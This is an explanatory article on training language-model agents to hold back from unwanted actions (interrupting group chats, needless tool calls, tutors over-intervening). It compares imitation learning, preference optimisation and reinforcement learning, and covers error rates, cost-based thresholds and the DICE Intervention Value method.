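# Training language-model agents to hold back from unwanted actions: imitation learning and preference optimisation

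## The choice between acting and doing nothing

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads what has happened so far and chooses what to do next, such as sending a message, running a web search or editing a file. Often the best choice is to do nothing. Training an agent to hold back means changing the model so that it does nothing at those moments but still acts at others. It is easy to make an agent act less often overall, but hard to remove only the unwanted actions.

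For example, an assistant might follow a group chat in which four colleagues are planning a conference. One of them writes that the hall is free on the 14th, but the booking posted an hour earlier is for the 12th. The assistant can point this out at once, or wait in case one of the other three does so in the next message. A minute later somebody asks who is bringing the projector, and the assistant has nothing to add.

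Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, a framework for assistants in group work, write this choice as a_t ∈ {∅, u_t}, where at turn t the agent either stays silent (∅) or produces an utterance u_t that the whole group sees. They count an utterance as appropriate only if the conversation contains evidence of a breakdown worth repairing, the utterance fits that breakdown, and it is likely to help without disrupting a discussion that was going well. OpenAI offered an assistant of this kind in ChatGPT's group chats, where the model followed the conversation and decided when to respond or stay quiet. The company began withdrawing the feature on July 9, 2026, to simplify the product, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

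A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. A language model's policy assigns a probability π(a | h) to each available action a, given the history h, and the agent either takes the most likely action or samples one according to these probabilities. The null action is the explicit choice to do nothing at a step, whether by staying silent, waiting or making no tool call. A chat model that must answer every message does not have this option, so better training will only improve its answers. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act unasked, makes this point about training environments that lack silence as an option, where the agent learns what to say but not whether to speak. Developers therefore represent silence as an output the model can produce, such as a one-word decision before any message.

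An action is unwanted if doing nothing would have served the user at least as well. Even a correct action can be unwanted. For example, if a colleague is already typing "The booking is for the 12th", the group does not need the same message from the assistant.

### Tool calls and tutoring

The same choice arises when an agent can call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine or a calculator. Here the null action is to answer from what the model knows. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) separates two kinds of unwanted call: redundant calls, which hand a tool a trivial task that the model could have done alone, and irrelevant calls, which rely on abilities that the tool does not have. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes current agents as calling tools "indiscriminately". It points out that each needless call costs money and that an agent can face dozens of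 these decisions in one session. The harm is easy to overlook because a needless search interrupts nobody.

Tutoring clearly shows how correct help can do harm. A tutor who steps in early takes over the learner's reasoning, but one who waits too long leaves the learner stuck. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a test called INT-BENCH. A model acting as the teacher reads a simulated student's reasoning fifty characters at a time. After each piece, it either waits for more or intervenes with a message, and it may intervene only once.

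Whether an agent should have acted depends on what would have happened if it hadn't, but an agent in real use can't observe both outcomes. To find out, Teo and colleagues first let the simulated student finish the problem alone, so they know whether it would have reached the right answer. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares withholding the tool, forcing the call, and leaving the decision to the model. A group conversation can't be rerun like this, so Yang and colleagues had several language models label each moment as one for speech or for silence, and sent disagreements and unclear cases to human reviewers. A "false" action in their data is therefore one that the annotators judged unnecessary, and that judgement is weaker evidence than seeing the student solve the problem alone.

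### Three ways to train the choice

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. A human annotator or a stronger model, the teacher, marks the right action y for each history h, and training adjusts the student model to lower the loss

L = −log π(y | h),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled action. Suppose the label is silence. If the model gives silence a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Lowering the loss makes silence more probable in that history and, since the probabilities sum to one, makes speech less probable. For a label of several words the loss adds up the same quantity over all of them (strictly over tokens, the word fragments in which models write).

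The formula does not account for the consequences of an error. When the decision is a single word, assigning a probability of 0.1 to the right choice incurs the same loss whether that choice was silence or speech. The people in the chat may care far more about one error, wrongly speaking or wrongly staying silent, than about the other.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same history, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the message about the hall, the chosen response might be silence and the rejected one a hasty correction. Unlike an imitation label, which contains only what the model should do, the pair also includes a response it should avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for learning from such pairs, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one and measures the change against a frozen copy of the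 model, called the reference model.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same input and scores each against the others. The result depends heavily on what the reward counts. A reward for good advice alone, for example, doesn't account for the disruption caused by interrupting. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a model to decide when to join a group conversation, and rewarded correct decisions to speak or to stay silent.

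### Counting the errors

An agent that may do nothing can make two kinds of error. The false-action rate is the share of moments calling for the null action at which the agent acts. The missed-action rate is the share of moments calling for action at which it does nothing. Mendi and Bent report both, calling them the false-intervention rate and the missed-intervention rate. Precision is the share of the agent's actions that were called for. Recall is the share of moments calling for action at which the agent acts, which equals one minus the missed-action rate.

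In an invented example, an assistant follows 1,000 moments of conversation, of which 100 call for it to speak. Its false-action rate is 30% and its missed-action rate is 10%, so it speaks at 270 of the 900 moments that call for silence and at 90 of the 100 that call for speech. Its recall is therefore 90%, but its precision is only 25%, because three in four of its 360 remarks are unwanted. Most groups would switch this assistant off, though neither error rate looks alarming by itself.

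This happens because few moments call for speech. If the same assistant faced 500 moments of each kind, it would make 450 wanted and 150 unwanted remarks, and its precision would rise to 75%. Real data are closer to the first mix. About 13% of the roughly 173,000 decision points that Mendi and Bent drew on call for intervention. Many tests use equal numbers of each kind. Yang and colleagues used 1,622 cases of each. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, also balanced their test of voice assistants, and the most restrained model in it had a false-action rate of 16.9% and a recall of 74.2%. In a conversation where one moment in ten calls for speech, those rates would make two of every three remarks unwanted.

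Plain accuracy is also misleading. The talkative assistant in the example decides correctly at 720 of its 1,000 moments, but an assistant that never speaks would be right at 900. Tang and colleagues warn about this when they ask researchers to report how rare the moments for action are. Recall alone is no more reliable. In *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of assistants that watch daily life through video, the model JoyAI had the highest recall, 20.00%, but an F1 score of 1.67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so these figures imply a precision below 1%.

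### What each error costs

How readily an agent should act depends on the price of each error. Let p be the probability, given the history, that the moment calls for action. Let C_false be the cost of an unwanted action and C_missed the cost of doing nothing when the user needed something, and let correct choices cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the moment called for silence, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper when

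(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed.

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_missed), so the agent should act when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If missing a needed remark is three times as bad as making an unwanted one, the threshold is 0.25. The assistant should then speak at p = 0.3, even though the group probably does not need the remark. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same threshold and show that correct choices can be scored as zero without changing the decision, because it depends only on how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one in each situation. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary classifiers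 use this threshold by default, and so does a language model that always takes the likelier of two actions, however bad each error is.

Horvitz applied this idea long before language-model agents, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He used it for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar. The threshold for acting could rise when the user was deep in another task, because an interruption would be more disruptive, and fall when the user was in a rush, because missing help would do more harm. The program could also ask the user, which was the best option when the probability fell between a lower threshold for asking and a higher one for acting.

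Tang and colleagues describe the limits of a threshold on p. The agent may have a good remark ready at one moment and a poor one at another with the same p, and only the good remark may be worth making. An agent that stays silent can also still speak later. In the hall example, waiting for one more message does little harm and may settle the matter, so the assistant should be more certain than the formula alone requires before it speaks immediately.

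### Operating point and discrimination

Suppose the assistant in the invented example estimates p accurately at every moment. It puts p at 0.8 for 60 moments, at 0.4 for 40, at 0.1 for 260 and below 0.02 for the remaining 640. With a threshold of 0.05, it speaks at 360 moments and produces the 270 unwanted and 90 wanted remarks. Other thresholds give different results from the same estimates. The last column counts an unwanted remark as 1 and a missed wanted remark as 3.

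| Threshold | Wanted remarks | Unwanted remarks | False-action rate | Missed-action rate | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 270 | 30% | 10% | 25% | 300 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 36 | 4% | 36% | 64% | 144 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 12 | 1.3% | 52% | 80% | 168 |
| Never speaks | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | none | 300 |

With these penalties, the talkative assistant incurs the same total penalty as one that never speaks. A threshold of 0.05 would make sense only if a missed remark were nineteen times as bad as an unwanted one. The threshold can also be too high. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.50 removes 24 unwanted remarks and 16 wanted ones, and the total penalty increases.

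The operating point is how readily an agent acts, and it differs in each row of the table. Discrimination is how well the agent separates moments that call for action from those that do not, and it is the same in every row because the estimates have not changed. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly picked moment calling for action gets a higher estimate than a randomly picked moment calling for silence, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The assistant in the table scores 0.88 whatever the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better discrimination.

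Mendi and Bent's results show why missed actions need to be distinguished from false ones. They ran Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, in two modes before any training on the task. When it had to decide at once, it missed only 2.6% of the moments that called for speech, but it also spoke at 98.9% of the moments that called for silence, so it was talking nearly all the time. When it could reason in writing first, the false-action rate fell to 23.2% and the missed-action rate rose to 57.9%. It now spoke more often when speech was right (42.1%) than when it was wrong, so it could tell the two apart to some extent, but its AUROC of 0.637 is closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect separation (1). The test covered 400 moments, of which only a few dozen called for speech, so the missed-action rates are rough.

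*Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent for group conversations, is much more cautious. On synthetic conversations, it stayed silent 97.4% of the time when the participants sorted the matter out themselves. It also stayed silent on 166 of the 720 errors it should have corrected, and made off-target remarks on only 7.

Some published systems do not provide the probability estimates needed to compute an AUROC. *Speak When You See It* (2026) instead compares such systems with a blind policy, which ignores the video the assistant is watching and responds according to the time since its last response. The blind policy is set to the same false-alarm rate as the system being tested. If the system does no better than the blind policy, the comparison gives no evidence that it can tell when to respond, even if its false-alarm rate is low.

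Without special training, many assistants act too readily. Xu and colleagues found false-action rates from 16.9% to 86.6% among voice models, and the teacher models used by Teo and colleagues intervened in about 90% of episodes. The commercial voice systems in *EgoVoice* (2026) were an exception. They hardly ever intervened, because their software waits for the user to speak.

Researchers who want to correct the tendency disagree about what to change. Some would keep imitation learning but choose better examples, expecting a model that sees enough well-timed silences to learn when to stay silent. Others train on preference pairs, because a pair can directly contrast an unwanted action with silence and teach the model to favour silence. A third group blames the reward. If an agent is rewarded only for correct outcomes, it loses nothing by interrupting, so they think the designer should penalise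 interruptions. Developers can also combine methods. *EgoVoice*, for example, does this with versions of its assistant trained by SFT and by DPO.

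## Why imitating a teacher's labels can produce too many actions

An agent sometimes acts too often after supervised fine-tuning because its labels call for too many actions, but good labels can also lead to this fault. The teacher may have known something that the student can't see, or the student may always act when only a slight majority of the labels call for action. The training examples may also leave out the student's own mistakes and the situations that follow from them. These causes need different fixes.

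### Training data without null actions

The SFT loss, −log π(y | h), depends only on the probability of the labelled action. If every label in a dataset is a tool call or a remark, the model can lower its loss by making the null action less likely in every history, and no example trains it to make that action more likely. The model may become very good at choosing between tools and still run a web search for facts it already knows, such as the capital of France.

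Public tool-calling datasets often have few or no examples where the right choice is not to call a tool. *When2Call* (2025), a test of whether models know when to call a tool, points out that popular training sets such as Hermes and APIGen don't cover these cases. Most benchmarks supply the correct tool and check how the model uses it, so a model that always calls a tool isn't penalised. The training set for Hammer, a family of small tool-calling models, does include such cases. According to *Tool-R0* (2026), it had around 210,000 examples and about 7,500 in which the available tools were irrelevant, or roughly one for every 28.

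A small share like this could be enough if irrelevant tools are easy to recognise, because SFT fits the labels separately for each kind of history. But these examples only teach the model to hold back when no tool matches the question, not when a tool matches but the model doesn't need it, such as a calculator for an easy sum.

Needless calls are common even in the easier case, where every tool is irrelevant. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* found that leading models called a tool in 19.8% of such cases, and open-source models in up to 37.5%. It attributes these calls to weak reasoning. But the models differ in both reasoning ability and training data, so the figures can't rule out gaps in the training data as the cause.

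Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) make the same criticism of tutoring data in *DICE*, a study of when a maths tutor should step in. Existing datasets pair every student turn with a teacher's reply, so a model learns what to say at each turn but never learns that it could let the student carry on. In their example, a human student works with SocraticLM, a tutor built to ask guiding questions. The student has to find the cost of copying and binding a manuscript ten times, including tax, and correctly answers 270 dollars. SocraticLM replies that the student seems to have left out the tax. The student switches to 250, then works back to 270, and SocraticLM suggests that there may still be a mistake. It accepts the answer only after the student sets out the whole calculation. SocraticLM also seems unable to check the sum here, which examples of silence would not have fixed.

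### Teachers who know the answer

People and models that label tutoring data can usually see the answer. Pal and colleagues argue that intervening always looks justified to an annotator who can see it, whereas a tutor in use has to judge from the student's words. A model trained on the labels would then learn to intervene as readily as the annotator, but without the annotator's evidence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model serves as its own teacher, calls the resulting loss of quality an imitation gap.

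Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what the student learns in this situation. Let z be everything the student sees, r the teacher's extra information, and q(a | z, r) the teacher's probability of taking action a. The student needs a single rule p(a | z) that can't depend on r. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best the student can do is to average the teacher's behaviour over everything r might have been:

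p*(a | z) = E[q(a | z, r) | z].

The remaining loss is the conditional mutual information I(A; R | Z), which measures how much r helps predict the teacher's action when z is already known. Training the student further can't remove it.

Suppose a student writes that 47 × 86 = 4,042, and the tutor model can't do this multiplication reliably. A teacher with the answer key stays silent when such a product is right and steps in when it is wrong. Every label is correct, but the model can't tell right products from wrong ones, so it learns to step in with a probability equal to the share of these products that were wrong.

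Hossain and colleagues also measured how much the hidden information helps. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, start solving maths problems, cut its attempts off partway, and had it continue with or without the reference solution. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 37% of the time without the solution and 77% with it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 95% and 99%. The solution therefore helped most when the work was going wrong, which is also when a tutor most needs to decide whether to step in.

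None of this favours action over silence by itself, because averaging can produce either. Knowing more can also make a teacher intervene less. When Teo and colleagues showed their teacher models the student's full attempt and whether it succeeded, interventions fell from 90% of episodes to 54%, and to under 3% of those in which the student was right. But an annotator with only an answer key can see that a line is wrong, not that the student would have corrected it in the next line, and so may still intervene too often.

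The size of the imitation gap also varies. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports relative losses of up to 17% when language models learned from a teacher with extra information. The same information harmed models trained to reason at length but helped ordinary instruction-following models.

### From a majority of labels to constant action

Take 100 moments that look identical to the student model, and suppose the teacher labelled 60 of them "speak" and 40 "stay silent". If the model speaks with probability p, its average loss is

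L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.6, so SFT fits the label frequency. The loss there is 0.67. If the teacher used hidden information to label every moment correctly, training can't reduce the loss below this value.

Whether the model speaks depends on decoding, the step that turns probabilities into an output. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option. At each of the 100 moments, the model gives speaking a probability of 0.6 and staying silent 0.4, so it speaks every time, even though only 60% of the labels were for acting. The table compares this with sampling from the model's probabilities, and adds a second set of moments with only 30 action labels.

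| "Speak" labels | Decoding | Wanted remarks | Unwanted remarks | Missed remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | Greedy | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 of 100 | Sampling | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| 30 of 100 | Greedy | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 of 100 | Sampling | 9 | 21 | 21 |

Greedy decoding makes fewer mistakes in total, but they are all of the same kind. With 60 action labels the false-action rate is 100%, and with 30 the missed-action rate is 100%. Imitation therefore produces too many actions in this way only if most labels on moments that look alike are action labels. In Mendi and Bent's data, where speech is rarely appropriate, a model that learned only how often to speak would never speak under greedy decoding.

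A designer can still use the fitted probability of speaking by comparing it with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If an unwanted remark is twice as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 0.67, so the model should stay silent when the fitted probability is 0.6, even though greedy decoding would make it speak.

Some overuse occurs in situations that the model could tell apart. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, recorded just before each model began its answer. The classifier predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. The models therefore had information that separates needed calls from needless ones, but made the needless calls anyway. Better training could teach a model to use information it already has, but it can't supply information the model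 lacks.

### Overshooting the label frequency

If SFT fits the label frequency and the model then samples from its own probabilities, the model should show a behaviour about as often as its teacher did. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) found a case where the behaviour became more frequent. They fine-tuned two small open models on comments that experienced teachers had written on school essays. The trained models included a question in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments in the training data.

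Closed questions, which imply a problem or an expected answer, were also more common in the models' comments (23%) than in the teachers' (12.5%). Criticism rose from 19% to 29%, and praise from 22% to 27%. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the models asked questions from below the teachers' rate to above it.

Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so greedy decoding can't have caused the increase. They kept each model's default top-p setting, which may explain part of it, because top-p can exclude the least likely words at each step and so favour common phrasings. The fine-tuned models also relied on stock expressions such as "Why is this relevant?" and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did.

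The 41.5% figure covers only comments that passed a check for accuracy and relevance, which about a quarter of the models' comments failed. Even if none of the failed comments contained a question, about 31% of all the models' comments would contain one, still above 27%.

This result concerns the style of comments that the models were asked to write, so the experiment didn't test whether they would comment when they should have stayed silent. It does show that a fine-tuned model can produce a behaviour more often than it appears in the training labels. A model may therefore act too often even if the share of action labels matches the desired rate of action.

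### Mistakes that the training data leave out

SFT trains the model on what the teacher did, without showing it which of its own actions would have been wrong. This matters little for a one-word decision labelled "silence", because training on that label already makes speaking less likely. It matters more when the training data contain only good remarks. An assistant that corrects dates too early could train on hundreds of well-timed corrections without ever seeing one of its own early corrections marked as a mistake.

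Even when the teacher's label is silence, the loss is the same whether the model assigns the remaining probability to a harmless "thanks" or to an interruption that derails a meeting.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) points out a similar gap in records of past behaviour, which contain only the action that somebody took. The study trained a controller that can step in while another agent uses tools. To find out where the alternatives would have led, it branched the simulated environment at each decision, forced each permitted intervention in turn and scored what followed. Training on these scores improved the controller's choices on stored decisions, but the benchmark score fell when the controller intervened continuously in full tasks. The average score improved only with a rule that handed control back after three repeated choices. Imitation is therefore not the only cause of excessive intervention,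 since a controller trained on scores for the alternatives can still step in too much.

Filtering the training data can widen the gap. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a model on decisions that followed written reasoning, they kept only reasoning that the model had produced itself and that had led to the right decision. This was sensible, because an explanation written to fit a known answer is a rationalisation. But it also meant that the training data contained no examples of the model's own faulty reasoning marked as wrong, which preference pairs can provide.

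### Situations the teacher never reached

An agent's actions change what it sees next. If the assistant in the group chat makes a needless remark, the chat history then includes that remark and people's replies to it. A teacher who would have stayed silent provides no examples of how to continue from there.

Small errors add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of doing something that takes it outside the situations its teacher covered. The chance that this happens at least once in 50 steps is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The agent then has to extrapolate, and may do so badly. For example, in training conversations where the assistant speaks often, the group usually wanted it to. A model that has already spoken too often might therefore treat its own messages as evidence that the group wants more.

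Pal and colleagues give an example in which one tutoring mistake leads to another. A student divides earnings of 300 dollars by a charge of 46 dollars per home and correctly gets six homes, but gives the remainder as 8 dollars instead of 24. SocraticLM accepts this. Several turns later it objects, using garbled arithmetic, and the student changes the remainder to 124. When the student reaches 24, SocraticLM asks for another try. One conversation can't prove that unfamiliar situations caused these mistakes, but it shows how a tutor's early mistake can create a situation that a competent teacher would rarely have faced.

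The recovery experiment by Hossain and colleagues also fits this account, since the model working alone did far worse when it started from its failed attempts (37%) than from its successful ones (95%). Part of that difference must come from problem difficulty, because a model fails more often on hard problems.

Having the teacher label situations that the student reaches by itself can make the problem of hidden information worse. In the standard method Hossain and colleagues examined, about 70% of the training updates came from attempts that never reached a right answer. On those attempts, the teacher's advantage depended most on the reference solution. The average gain on competition maths was 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.14 for the 8-billion one. When they trained mostly on attempts that reached the right answer, the gains were between 3.2 and 3.8 points at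 every model size.

### Auditing the labels with Intervention Value

Pal and colleagues tested whether a labeller who can see the answer recommends interventions that don't help. They started from SocraTeach, a synthetic collection of tutoring conversations about maths word problems, and had a language model write an easier and a harder version of each problem. GPT-5 then read each student response along with the reference solution and chose one of six actions. Five are interventions, such as repairing the arithmetic or giving a conceptual hint. The sixth, "accept and advance", is the null action, in which the tutor briefly acknowledges the answer and moves on. After cleaning, the dataset had 20,477 labelled moments, and 61% of the labels were interventions.

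To judge these labels, they defined the Intervention Value of an action a in a situation x as

IV(x, a) = μ(x, a) − μ(x, a₀),

where a₀ is the null action and μ is the progress that the student is expected to make in the next response. A positive value means that the intervention helps. Zero means that the student would have done as well without it, and a negative value means that it sets the student back.

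Pal and colleagues estimated the value of an action by simulating both the action and doing nothing. A template turns the action into a tutor's message, and a language model playing the student replies to it several times. A judge model scores each reply 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress or 0 for none. The same student also replies several times to the null action, and the difference between the two average scores is the action's estimated value. For example, if four replies to a hint score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, they average 0.75. If four replies to the null action, a plain acknowledgement, score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, they average 0.625, so the hint's estimated value is 0.125.

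By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in GPT-5's labels had zero or negative value, despite instructions to choose the smallest appropriate action. Plain SFT would have trained the tutor to copy these unwanted actions.

It is less clear that the answer key caused the problem. Pal and colleagues compared labels from the original conversations with labels for student responses they had constructed from the solution steps of the easier and harder problems. The labels from the conversations had a lower average value than those for either the easier or the harder problems, so the researchers argue that difficulty alone can't explain the difference. But GPT-5 saw the reference answer for both the original and the constructed responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the answer's effect. The constructed responses also included deliberate errors and confusions, which give a tutor something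 specific to fix. A direct test would label the same moments with and without the answer and compare the values.

### Weighting the labels by their value

The repair keeps imitation learning but trusts some labels more than others. A null label gets a weight w of 1, and an intervention label gets max(IV, 0). The new loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ) + β (1/N) Σ KL(π(· | xᵢ) ‖ π_SFT(· | xᵢ)).

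The first part is a weighted SFT loss. An intervention worth 0.5 counts half as much as a null label, and a useless or harmful one doesn't count at all. Because the value estimates are noisy, the second part penalises the new policy for moving away from π_SFT, the policy that plain SFT produced. Pal and colleagues set β, the strength of this penalty, to 0.05. For a harmful intervention, the first part is zero and only the penalty remains, so the method stops rewarding harmful labels but never directly lowers the probability of the labelled actions.

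The weights also change the balance of the labels. Suppose half of the interventions have a weight of zero and the rest average 0.5 (an invented figure). Interventions are 61% of the labels but would then make up only about 28% of the total weight. Random weights with the same average would shift the balance just as far, so if the tutor intervenes less, that is not in itself evidence that the value estimates are accurate.

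On held-out moments, Pal and colleagues measured over-intervention, which means stepping in when the student is already right.

| Model | Before training | Plain SFT | Value-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.47% | 10.51% | 3.18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.78% | 1.76% | 1.37% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 38.42% | 4.64% | 2.79% |

Value weighting helped every model, but plain SFT had already achieved most of the reduction. Once the labels included a null action, the models learned to use it through ordinary imitation. This supports the explanation that null actions were missing from the labels more than the explanation that the teacher had the answer key. The trained policy also received the reference solution and answer in its input, so the experiment did not test the case where the teacher has the answer and the student doesn't.

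The weighted 7B model also agreed with GPT-5's held-out labels more often than the plain SFT model did (85.0% against 76.4%). This is surprising because the weighted method discounts many of GPT-5's labels, and it suggests that the weighting did more than remove bad interventions.

Pal and colleagues tested full tutoring sessions in which a simulated student had 20 turns to work through the easy, original and hard versions of a problem. They added a small penalty for intervening, so the most likely intervention had to be about 1.28 times as probable as accepting to be chosen. The student solved all three versions in 56.4% of sessions with the DICE tutor and 37.6% with SocraticLM. The over-intervention rate was 0.028 with DICE and 0.420 with SocraticLM, and sessions averaged 11.9 and 14.9 turns respectively. The over-intervention rate is calculated over all turns, not only those at which the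 student was right, so it is not a false-action rate.

The sessions don't show how much of this lead came from the value weights, because none of them used a tutor with the plain SFT policy. DICE also had a separate verifier that checked each acceptance against the reference answer. Without the verifier, the rate at which the tutor accepted wrong final answers rose from zero to 0.291, so the policy alone often failed to intervene when the student needed help.

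In a smaller test on single problems, the DICE tutor's over-intervention rate depended heavily on its decision rule. When the tutor took the most probable of the six actions, the rate was 0.007. When it intervened if the total probability of the five interventions exceeded 0.5, the rate was 0.707, and the student solved only 12% of the problems. Raising that threshold to 0.8 reduced the rate to 0.034 and increased the share solved to 85.1%. The label frequencies may explain this difference, because "Accept and advance" is the most common single label, at 39%, but the interventions together make up 61%. A model that had learned only these frequencies would always accept if it chose the most probable action, and always intervene if it compared the interventions' total probability with 0.5.

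All of these results depend on simulated students, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the results are evidence about simulated tutoring, not about whether people learn or remember more. A simulated student that follows every hint makes interventions seem more valuable than they are, and one too weak to use a hint makes them seem useless. The judge may also favour replies that echo the tutor. Using the same student and judge for both actions cancels an error only if the error affects both actions equally. Intervention Value measures only the effect on the next response, so it misses a hint that helps three steps later, and it doesn't count what a learner loses by never finding the mistake alone.

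## The case for imitation with better-chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in preference for action, since it learns from labels of silence as readily as from labels of speech. Defenders of imitation can therefore attribute over-action to two things the developer controls, the training examples and the probability threshold above which the agent acts. If they are right, a model trained on enough silences of the right kind and given a sensible threshold needs neither preference pairs nor a new reward. DICE's value-weighted imitation is one fix of this kind. The others change which moments the model trains on, who labels them, or how the agent uses its learned probabilities.

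### Training on the decision alone

Mendi and Bent provide the simplest evidence. Their synthetic group conversations contain 173,000 decision points, about 13% of which call for speech. At each point, the model outputs one symbol to speak or another to stay silent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on this output symbol. Without reasoning, the model's false-action rate fell from 98.9% to 27.6%, and its missed-action rate after training was 7.9%.

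Fine-tuning can't have only changed how readily the model speaks. When the untrained model reasoned before deciding, it had a similar false-action rate (23.2%) but caught only 42.1% of the moments that called for speech. The fine-tuned model caught 92.1%, so it was much better at telling when to speak and when to stay silent. The published rates fit a test with 38 moments that called for speech, which means the fine-tuned model missed three. One more miss would have raised its missed-action rate from 7.9% to 10.5%. The false-action rate is more reliable because it is based on about 360 moments.

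In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) built the dataset and trained their own classifiers. One, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had a false-action rate of only 4.4% but missed 52.1% of the moments that called for speech. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 moments, of which 130 call for speech.

| Model | False-action rate | Missed-action rate | Wanted remarks | Unwanted remarks | Precision |
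|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% | 127 | 860 | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% | 55 | 202 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT, no reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 4.4% | 52.1% | 62 | 38 | 62% |

The fine-tuned Qwen model is better for users who consider a missed remark more than about 3.5 times as bad as an unwanted one, and the fine-tuned Llama model is better for other users. This comparison is rough because the Llama figures come from the earlier study, not from the same 400 test moments.

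The Llama result was typical of the dataset. Nama and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models missed about half of the warranted interventions on average, even at larger sizes. Greedy decoding should produce this result when few labels call for speech. SFT doesn't always make an agent act too much, since training on mostly silent labels made these models too quiet.

Training on the decision alone made Qwen3-8B worse at deciding after reasoning. When Mendi and Bent asked the fine-tuned model to reason first, its macro-F1 was 0.367, against 0.536 for the untrained model in the same mode. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for speech and silence, so it doesn't reward a model for always choosing the more common action. The training may not harm every model, since a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B scored 0.562 with reasoning and the untrained version scored 0.494. But Mendi and Bent wanted to keep the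 reasoning so that developers could inspect it, which they can't do when a model decides at once.

### Matching the proportions of speech and silence

Developers often add examples of a rare action so that the model doesn't ignore it. Mendi and Bent tested the effect on an agent that should usually stay silent. They trained three versions of the reasoning model, with speech as the right answer in 13%, 38% or 50% of the examples, and left everything else the same. The loss counted only the final decision, so the model kept its own way of reasoning. In the test data, speech was the right answer at its natural rate of about 13%.

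| Share of speech examples in training | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Implied threshold for speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.536 | 0.637 | – |
| 13% | 0.455 | Not measured | 0.50 |
| 38% | 0.372 | Not measured | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.357 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Performance fell as speech became commoner in training, while discrimination hardly moved. The last column is not from the study. It follows from the way that the proportions of two classes affect a fitted probability. Let s be the share of moments that call for speech, and let odds be the probability of speech divided by the probability of silence. If the added examples are otherwise typical of their kind, a model that fits its training data perfectly learns

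odds in training = odds in use × [s_train / (1 − s_train)] / [s_use / (1 − s_use)].

Balancing the classes raises the share of speaking examples from 13% to 50%, which multiplies the odds of speech by 6.7. At a moment when the group would want a remark 15% of the time, the odds are 0.18 in use but 1.18 in the balanced training set. The model's predicted probability of speech is then 54%, and greedy decoding makes it speak. It will speak whenever the true probability is above 13%. By the cost formula, that threshold is right only if a missed remark is 6.7 times as bad as an unwanted one, which a developer who balances the classes assumes, probably without meaning to.

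This supports the case for imitation, because the fault is easy to correct. The developer can train on the natural proportions, or keep the balanced data and divide the model's odds by 6.7 before applying a threshold.

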